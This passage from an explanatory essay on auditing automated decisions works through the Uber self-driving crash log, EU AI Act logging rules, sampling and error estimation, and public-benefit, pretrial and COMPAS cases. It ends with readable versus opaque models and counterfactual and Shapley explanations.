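| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the predicted path goes back to "stationary" whenever the class changes. The software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could not calculate movement from a single position. Once it had classed an object as a vehicle or bicycle for a moment, it predicted that the object would travel along its lane. It had no expected direction for an "other" object and treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software predicted each time that she would stay put or move parallel to the car. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because she was away from any crosswalk and the designers had not provided for people who cross elsewhere.

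The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the impact. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held back braking for a full second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. By the end of the delay, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limits allowed. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

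Without the log, the other evidence would have been misleading. The log shows that the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. In the video from the forward cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before it, which suggests that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react. The car was also slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact, and someone with only a speed record might have concluded that it was braking for her. No sensor had reported a fault. The discarded positions and the silent second would have been very hard to find without the log, although investigators also needed Uber's account of the design to explain the pattern in it.

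The log also helps show when the decisive mistake happened. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Under its own braking limits it needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction then would have been just in time. The emergency rules made the crash worse, but by the time they took effect the car could no longer stop within those limits.

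Some faults were not in the software's log. Video from a camera facing the operator showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber could have reviewed such videos all along but rarely did. Volvo's emergency braking left no record either, because Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, so Volvo had to estimate its effect by simulation. The simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, found that the braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

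The log came from Uber, which had an interest in the result. Investigators compared it with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and the two agreed on how the car had moved, but the recorders didn't show how Uber's software had classified the woman. Because Uber had kept the raw sensor data, it could also run the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained many changes, and the result doesn't show which ones helped.

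Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The fleet had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and its cars were the striking vehicle in only two. Logs from the uneventful drives probably contained the same discarded positions, and an auditor who sampled those logs might have found the fault before it killed anyone.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 will require a system's supplier and the organisation using it to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months.

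These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex) postponed them from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For example, a private lender that launched a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and left it unchanged would never have to log its decisions under the Act.

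The right to an explanation has a different start date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not change the dates of duties it did not mention. People can ask for an explanation if an organisation relies on a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It is unclear how useful this right will be before December 2027, because most of the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed.

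Even when applied in full, Article 86 requires much less than a path audit. The lender might satisfy it by telling the applicant that her score was 626, that the cut-off was 640 and that her short time with her employer counted against her. She could then learn that her employment record was wrong, but the lender would not have to find out whether a program had put the zero there.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone was not enough. As of August 2026, Parliament was still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR,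 according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

### How long to keep the records

Six months is a short time for a lender because borrowers may take years to default, and by then the lender may have deleted the records that would explain why it approved their loans. But the GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and a log of everyone's payslips and letters puts those people at serious risk if somebody steals it.

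Records for a system like the lender's are cheap to store. At 1 megabyte per decision, 50,000 decisions a year fill 50 gigabytes. Video from a fleet of cars costs much more to store, and so do a large language model's activations. If a model computes 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token, and each number takes two bytes, a file of 10,000 tokens produces 20 gigabytes of activations. It is better to keep the input and the weights and recompute the activations when somebody needs them.

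A company can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a record, so secrecy is a poor reason not to keep one. In the phone contract case, the court held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A lender that buys its scores from a supplier can ask for a similar arrangement in its contract, such as a guarantee that the supplier will keep each version of its scoring model and rerun it for an auditor.

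A reasonable compromise is to keep full records of every decision until most complaints and early outcomes have come in. After that, the lender could keep only the disputed cases and a random sample, under tighter access. Removing names from that sample hinders an auditor little, but removing age, postcode or ethnicity can prevent the auditor from seeing that one group suffers most of the errors. The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data to detect bias when no other method works, but requires them to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Anyone who later doubts the correction may therefore have to collect the data again.

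### Choosing the cases

If tracing one decision takes two hours, tracing all 50,000 decisions from a year would take 100,000 hours. The lender therefore has to choose which decisions to trace, and any method of choosing will miss some errors.

Complaints are easy to collect, and a high share of them lead to real errors. But they rarely come from people who don't know that anything went wrong, who lack the time or confidence to object, or who gained from the mistake, for example by receiving a loan they should not have.

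A random sample includes all of these people in proportion and is the most direct way to measure the overall error rate, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a fault affects 1 decision in 1,000, a random sample of 200 decisions has an 82% chance of containing no case of it.

An auditor can instead sample more heavily where an error would do more harm. Suppose the lender made 9,000 small loan decisions and 1,000 large ones. The auditor checks 100 of the small ones and finds 2 errors, then checks 300 of the large ones and finds 9. The raw error rate, 11 in 400 or 2.75%, is misleading because large loans are overrepresented in the sample. Each small loan in the sample stands for 90 decisions and each large one for 3.33, so the estimate is (2 × 90) + (9 × 3.33) = 210 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2.1%. This method depends on how well the auditor can judge where errors would do the most harm.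 At Tempe, an auditor looking for dangerous moments might have selected drives with hard braking and missed the fault, which was a failure to brake.

The auditor can also have a computer search the checked decisions for groups with unusually high error rates, such as telephone applicants under 30. This can reveal faults that don't show in the average. But if the search covers 200 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, about 10 will look bad even if nothing is wrong, so the auditor has to confirm each finding on fresh cases. The search misses errors that affect everyone equally, as well as groups that the records don't identify. It also needs many decisions with known correct answers, and a new system has few of these.

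In the first months, it is probably best to trace every serious complaint and spend most of the remaining time on a random sample, because nobody yet knows enough about the system to choose cases more precisely. Weighted samples and searches become more useful as traced cases accumulate.

### Estimating how many errors the auditors missed

After two auditors have separately searched a set of decisions for errors, a method called capture–recapture can estimate how many errors remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

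Suppose that one auditor finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the errors, then her 24 are 40% of the total:

total ≈ (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

That leaves 60 − 42 = 18 errors that neither has seen. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. A 95% range for the total runs from about 42, which would mean no unseen errors, to about 75.

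The larger problem is that some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. The first auditor finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 48% and 8%. On average, the first finds 24 + 6 = 30, the second finds 19.2 + 4.8 = 24, and the number that both find is (40 × 0.6 × 0.48) + (60 × 0.1 × 0.08) = 12. These three figures are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60, but 58 errors remain unseen instead of 18.

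The estimate is too low because both auditors find the same easy errors. This overlap makes them look more thorough than they are, and it lowers the estimate because the formula divides by it. Sharing a checklist or the same training will make this worse. Neither auditor can find an error that has left no trace in the records, such as an overwritten employment field, so the method cannot count it.

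The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if the auditors divide the files between them or if one of them reports errors that aren't real. When they have worked separately on the same files and checked each other's findings, it is sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Veterans' claims and Medicare reviews

People outside an organisation usually have to work from whatever it releases. Two American programmes in 2026 show how far that takes them.

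The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to decide some claims from the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. According to Task & Purpose, the software extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies coded rules. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined these decisions in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) and found that at least 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the family's favour and had other defects, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. A lawyer interviewed in Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) put the number reviewed at 8,100.

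Most of these defects concern what the department wrote down. VA OIG found legal errors in at least 2% of decisions, with an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The omissions are still serious for anyone who wants to trace a decision, because a widow who appeals can't tell from such a letter which points the department has already accepted.

The inspectors could go further than the families because they had access to the department's records. They traced the defects to the automation rules and warned that the defects would recur until the department fixed the rules. They also found that the department checked automated claims less rigorously than manual ones. The department's own quality staff agreed with the inspectors about the errors.

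Six months later, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that VA employees blamed an automated tool, meant to speed up the review of claims, for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Staff accounts are valuable because employees see failures that never appear in published tables, but they can't establish how common those failures are, because staff remember the bad cases. Fox News reported that an earlier official review of 60 automated claims for high blood pressure found wrong decisions in more than a quarter. Even if those 60 were a random sample, 16 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 17% to 39%.

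The tool's mistakes are also hard to separate from human ones. One VA program, Automated Decision Support, collects the evidence for a claim but does not set the final disability rating, as its former director of automation told The War Horse. If such a program misses a medical record and an employee then rejects the claim, the file shows an ordinary human decision. To find the program's error, an outsider would need a list of what it retrieved to compare with what was available.

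The second programme is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Since January 2026, it has required patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that their pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. By June, members of Congress were pressing for more data, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

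Much of what the public now knows came from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that EFF's first release of about 1,000 pages contained evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. These include letters that the agency in charge of Medicare sent between January and March. According to Hanson, the agency used them to challenge four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

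An outsider can work out from such letters which companies had trouble, when the agency knew and what it demanded. The letters and the payment rules together provide a motive for excessive denials. But a motive and a pattern don't show why a company refused a particular patient. Staff shortages, a badly written coverage rule and a faulty model could each produce the same backlog and denials. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would need the request as the doctor sent it, the software's output and the reviewer's changes.

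The programme's main safeguard is that a human clinician must review every denial. The Polish job centres had a similar safeguard, and their clerks hardly ever used it. Whether the Medicare reviewers do better depends on how long they spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, and the companies could record both.

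## Tracing a decision through a model that can be read

An auditor with a full record of a decision can recalculate a readable model's output by hand. If the result differs from the recorded output, the fault is in the software or the record. If they match, the auditor checks each input against the original documents and asks whether each rule or weight makes sense. The auditor can then correct any suspect input, rule or weight and recalculate to see whether the decision changes.

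### Points scores

The invented lender's telephone applicant scored 500 + 126 + 40 − 35 = 631, against a threshold of 640. The sum is right, her income matches her payslip, and her employer confirms the four years. That leaves the 35-point penalty to examine. Without it, she would have scored 666 and got the loan.

The threshold also determines how big an error has to be to change the decision. She fell short by 9 points. Understating her income by €1,000 would have lowered her score by only 3 points, so correcting that mistake alone would not have got her the loan. Leaving out a year of employment would have lowered it by 10 points, so correcting that would have got her the loan.

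Some American courts use points-based scores to advise judges on whom to release before trial. San Francisco's score uses nine questions. In July 2017, according to ABC7 News, the answer on one man's form to whether he had served an earlier sentence was "no". WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) reports that he had spent three months in jail. The judge followed the score's recommendation and released him. Five days later someone shot a man dead, and the police arrested the released man as one of two suspects. Anyone who compared the form with his jail record could have found the error.

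It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. The city's Sheriff's Office recently reviewed 22 of these assessments and reported that they were 98% accurate. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) objects that staff completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, so the sample was far too small. The objection is sound, though the court had a reason to be critical because it wanted to give the work to another agency.

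The 98% is also ambiguous. A single faulty assessment among 22 would lower the figure to 95.5%, so 98% can't be the share of assessments that were entirely correct. If it is the share of correct answers, about 4 of the 198 answers were wrong. Those errors could be in four different people's forms, which would affect 18% of the people whose forms the office checked.

### Additive models

The lender's score adds the same 3 points for every extra €1,000. In an additive model, the contribution of each input can follow a curve, so that risk stays flat until the age of 50, say, and then climbs. When the model predicts a probability, the contributions usually add up to the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

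log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is the curve for one input x. To turn the total back into a probability, the auditor calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. For one elderly patient with low oxygen and asthma, the calculation runs as follows:

| Term | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Risk so far |
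|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Age | +0.8 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Low oxygen | +1.1 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Asthma | −0.7 | −1.8 | 14% |

If the hospital admits only patients whose risk is above 20%, it will send this patient home. Without the asthma term, her risk would be 25% and she would be admitted. Asthma affects the lungs, so a doctor would expect it to make pneumonia more dangerous, and the term's minus sign should make an auditor suspicious.

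Auditors should compare terms in log-odds, because a term's effect in percentage points depends on the other terms in the sum. The asthma term roughly halves any patient's odds of dying. It lowers this patient's risk by 11 percentage points, but would lower the risk of a young patient with normal oxygen by less than 3.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the real case behind this example. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of its methods produced if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

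The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this. The test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients, so the rule made predictions for them more accurate.

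The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women may also have received more intensive care, and a network might have treated pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They caught the problem before any of these models guided patients' care.

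Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had a term for each of 46 inputs and 10 more for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The asthma term was again negative, so asthma lowered the predicted risk. The researchers proposed either deleting the term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

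Deleting the asthma term may not be enough, because the model then predicts the same risk for an asthmatic as for a similar patient without asthma. Doctors have to estimate the right value for the term, because few asthmatics in the data went without intensive treatment. Retraining the model without the asthma input could be worse, because related inputs, such as wheezing, might carry part of the false benefit and make it harder to find.

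Caruana and colleagues found more problems in the other terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The people who prepared the data had apparently entered normal rates as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

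Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict whether patients would soon return to hospital. That is too many to read, but an auditor can sort them by how much they added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four terms counted hospital stays over the patient's whole history, the last year, the last six months and the last three months, so a stay last month counts in all four. With the other terms unchanged, removing the largest of the four lowers the risk only to 91%, while removing all four lowers it to 82%. An auditor who tests overlapping terms one at a time will therefore underestimate their combined effect.

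### Decision trees

A decision tree is easier to trace because each case follows a single route through it. Suppose a hospital uses a tree to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The first split is on oxygen level, and patients at 90% or above go home. Patients below 90% are then split on asthma, and those with asthma go home while the rest are admitted. For an asthmatic with a level of 88%, the auditor has two facts to check, the oxygen level and the asthma diagnosis. The patient would have been admitted without the asthma diagnosis, and age had no effect on the decision.

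The auditor should also look up how many training patients ended at the same point. If there were 50 and 3 of them died, the death rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, which is weak support for sending anyone home. The auditor should also check measurements close to a cut-off. If the oxygen sensor is accurate only to within two points, a patient with a reading of 91% may have been sent home only because of sensor error.

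Repairing a tree can be harder than repairing an additive model, because a large tree may split on asthma in a dozen places and someone has to find them all.

### Eligibility rules in Michigan and Tennessee

Government software that decides who qualifies for a benefit often consists of hundreds of rules written by people. To trace a refusal, an auditor needs to know which rules the software applied, which facts it used, and which other ways of qualifying it never checked.

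NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare inflammatory disease. In August 2025 she applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. The state refused her, stating that she was not disabled and earned too much. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some disabled people. In a hypothetical example, if the limit is $2,500 a month and a disabled applicant earns $4,000, the program should count $2,000 and accept her. If the system wrongly records her as not disabled, it counts all $4,000 and refuses her. The income rule works correctly in both cases, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

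Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, found the mistake by comparing the refusal with information the state already held. She thinks the system failed to identify Noon as disabled. The state approved the application in January 2026, but Kolosova could not find out why the system had gone wrong because she could not get a meeting with officials.

Nobody has published a count of the people affected. Kolosova's organisation hears from perhaps two or three people a month about refusals under the same scheme. Some of those refusals may be correct, and some people who were wrongly refused may never call. Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, says it found no anomalies that routinely cause such refusals, and the state says it knows of no widespread problem.

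A second fault in Michigan's system seems to have been the order in which it applied its rules. In 2024 a lobbyist for mental health services warned the state that the system was automatically enrolling disabled people in a plan that covers little beyond family planning. Since January 2025 the system has had to consider every other kind of coverage before it approves that plan. The state says it did not make this change to correct an error, but it is the change one would expect if the program had been stopping at the first plan that fitted.

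In Tennessee, people who had lost Medicaid coverage sued in 2020, and a federal judge ruled for them in 2024. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* reports that the system often failed to load the right data and put people in the wrong households. The plaintiffs alleged that around 250,000 people were affected, according to *Federal court*, an article by the legal advocacy group NCLEJ. The judge wrote of thousands of families and criticised the state for taking months to fix errors it knew about.

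The lawsuit also made it possible to trace individual cases. In *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, Pradhan and Liss describe a family whose records the state had merged with another family's. According to a legal declaration, the causes were a worker's typing mistake in 2017 and the rules for moving old records into the new system.

### Home care in Arkansas

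In January 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed and gave the task to an algorithm. A bedridden 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. She was among the 47% of participants who lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the case against the state, puts the number at about 4,000 of 8,000.

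Some of those cuts followed from rules the state had chosen, but others came from a mistake in the program. The Markup (2020) reports that during the lawsuit, advocates discovered that the company implementing the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that cut the hours of hundreds of people.

The algorithm filled 16 pages, and a person with enough time could follow it. Yet the director of the state agency and his senior staff testified that they did not understand it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' fact sheet *ARChoices*. A single point, for example for a recent fever, could make a huge difference to a patient's hours, according to a Guardian article extracted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given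 the public adequate notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

In Arkansas and Tennessee, much of the tracing happened because somebody sued. Even when a readable model makes an audit possible, someone outside the agency may have to force one.

### A wrong answer in a secret score

COMPAS is a set of scores that American courts and prisons use to predict, among other things, whether a person will commit another crime. Its maker, formerly called Northpointe, has described a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, but keeps the weights secret.

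Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, got around this. A parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had not broken a prison rule in ten years. He found that a staff member had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Without the weights, he couldn't tell whether that answer had affected his score.

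Rodríguez asked other prisoners to show him their forms. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Another man had his answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no" in a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. The reassessment was in effect an intervention, which means changing one part of the path to see whether the output changes. The drop in score is good evidence that the answer mattered, though it came from another man's form.

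A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same score. He still won parole and left prison that May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, cite this as a case of wrong criminal-history data, but question 19 asks for an opinion about conduct in prison. The case proves only that one wrong entry affected one man. Rudin and colleagues also looked for errors in criminal histories by comparing public records from Broward County, Florida, with people's COMPAS scores, and found several people with long or serious records and very low scores. One person, whose convictions or charges included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery, scored 1,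 the lowest possible risk.

Low scores are more informative here than high ones. A high score could reflect something missing from the public records. But according to Northpointe's description, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so a long record should always raise it. Rudin and colleagues conclude that when people with long records got low scores, someone had probably entered their details wrongly or left them out. They could not confirm any case without the original forms and the formula.

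They also tested whether Northpointe's description was accurate. If a score falls in a straight line with age, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors, should lie on a straight line too. Instead, the lowest general scores fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that. This suggests that the published description was misleading, at least for Broward County, although the test assumes that there are people with no other risk factors at most ages.

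The form's length is a problem because each question is another chance for a mistake. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, about 25% of 137-question forms (0.99¹³⁷) would have no mistakes, and about 40% would have two or more. With nine questions, as in San Francisco, about 91% would have none. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they warn that a 1% error rate on more than 100 questions could put several mistakes on almost everyone's form.

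### A correct calculation of the wrong thing

A perfect check of inputs and arithmetic would still miss some errors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

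Black patients in the data had lower medical costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, though it did not use race as an input. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise their share to 46.5%. They studied about 50,000 patients at one hospital, but by industry estimates, such tools covered around 200 million Americans a year.

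An auditor tracing one of these scores would have found correct bills, correct sums and an accurate forecast of cost. The researchers found the error by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. A path audit can catch this kind of mistake only if the auditor also checks whether the model predicts what the organisation needs to know. The asthma case is similar, because the project predicted deaths among treated patients when it needed to predict who would die without treatment.

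### Should important decisions require readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should usually use models people can read when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to using an opaque model and then explaining its decisions with a separate method. If the explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know whether their case is one of those.

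Her second argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or the number of past arrests, many models tend to be about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. For the Florida data, she gives a model with three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for an important decision if a readable one performs as well.

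Critics reply that some tasks need opaque models. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing, so a score that gives points for each pixel would be no easier to understand than a neural network, and probably much less accurate. The same is true of speech and ordinary text. Rudin has worked on networks that compare parts of an image with parts of known examples, which makes them easier to understand, but a person still can't follow their full calculation. Her proposal also allows an opaque model where no readable one performs as well.

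Another objection is that people may not notice errors in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had more to take in. This is a good reason to have an auditor with time and a procedure check for errors. The Arkansas officials had their algorithm in front of them and still missed the error.

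The cost in accuracy varies with the data. Caruana and colleagues reported these AUC figures:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model did as well as the opaque ones, or slightly better. But on the project's other pneumonia dataset, choosing logistic regression over a neural network meant wrongly ranking about 90 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients. Better additive models might have closed some of that gap, but they did not yet exist.

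Newer comparisons mostly support Rudin where the data fit in a table. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque models are also improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neural network that beat earlier leading methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. An average over many datasets can't show which model will work best for a particular hospital or lender, so each should train a readable model on its own data and measure how its accuracy compares with an opaque model's.

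These comparisons probably understate the value of a readable model, because errors like the asthma rule raise a model's measured accuracy. London's preference for tested accuracy over explanation has the same weakness when the test uses old records. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the asthma error, but only by putting asthmatics at risk, whereas reading the rule exposed it without endangering anyone. For a new system that works from a table of facts, a readable model is therefore usually worth a small loss of measured accuracy.

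## Explaining an opaque model from its inputs and outputs

An auditor can't check an opaque model's calculation by hand, but she can run the model on inputs she chooses and see the outputs. Suppose the lender has replaced its points score with a neural network that gives each application an approval probability, and the lender approves anyone who gets 45% or more. The network gave one man 80%, and he never made a payment. His application was ordinary except for a high income and an address in an expensive postcode. The auditor wants to know how much each of these contributed to the 80%.

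### Changing one input and running the model again

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes an input, leaves the rest alone and reruns the model:

effect of input j = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ changed to xⱼ′)

Here f is the model, x is the application as the lender received it, and xⱼ′ is the new value of input j. If the man's payslip shows half the income he stated on his form, the auditor enters the true figure and sees whether the network would still have approved him. The replacement value is the test's only baseline. The answer is faithful because it comes from the model itself, as long as the auditor has the version that made the decision.

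Sometimes there is no obvious replacement value, and the auditor wants the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, search for the nearest case on which the model is exactly undecided:

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to f(x̂) = ½

The double bars measure the distance between the altered case x̂ and the real one. In their illustration, a model recommends against bail for an unemployed man of 40 with two prior arrests. It would recommend release if he were 54, or if he had no arrests. Neither giving him a job nor removing one arrest changes the recommendation. The smallest change that reverses it is to make him 45 *and* remove one arrest. An auditor who tried only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the second arrest didn't matter. For the models they studied, a search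 took less than a second on a 2017 laptop.

Which change counts as "smallest" depends on the units, because somebody has to decide whether five years of age is a bigger change than one arrest. Inputs that normally move together are a bigger problem. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that varying income while holding net worth constant may not mean much. The altered application may be one that nobody would submit, in which case the model's response to it is a poor guide to how it treats real people.

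An auditor can also pair every application with a copy that differs only in the recorded gender, and count the decisions that change. Any change shows that the model uses gender. Finding no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other inputs may carry the same information. The hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs didn't take race as an input, so an auditor couldn't have tested it for racial bias this way.

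### Shapley values

Single changes don't add up when inputs work together. To see this, the auditor chooses a baseline, here a typical applicant, and runs the network on all four combinations:

| Income | Postcode | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 10% |
| His | Typical | 30% |
| Typical | His | 20% |
| His | His | 80% |

Replacing the income in his real application with a typical one lowers his score by 60 points, and replacing only the postcode lowers it by 50. These effects add up to 110 points, although his score is only 70 above the baseline. If we start from the baseline instead, substituting his income raises the score by 20 points and substituting only his postcode raises it by 10, which adds up to only 30.

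The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added. If income comes first, it adds 20 points and the postcode then adds 50. If the postcode comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 60. The average contribution is therefore 40 points for income and 30 for the postcode.

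income: (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points

postcode: (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 points

These do add up to 70. For p inputs, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

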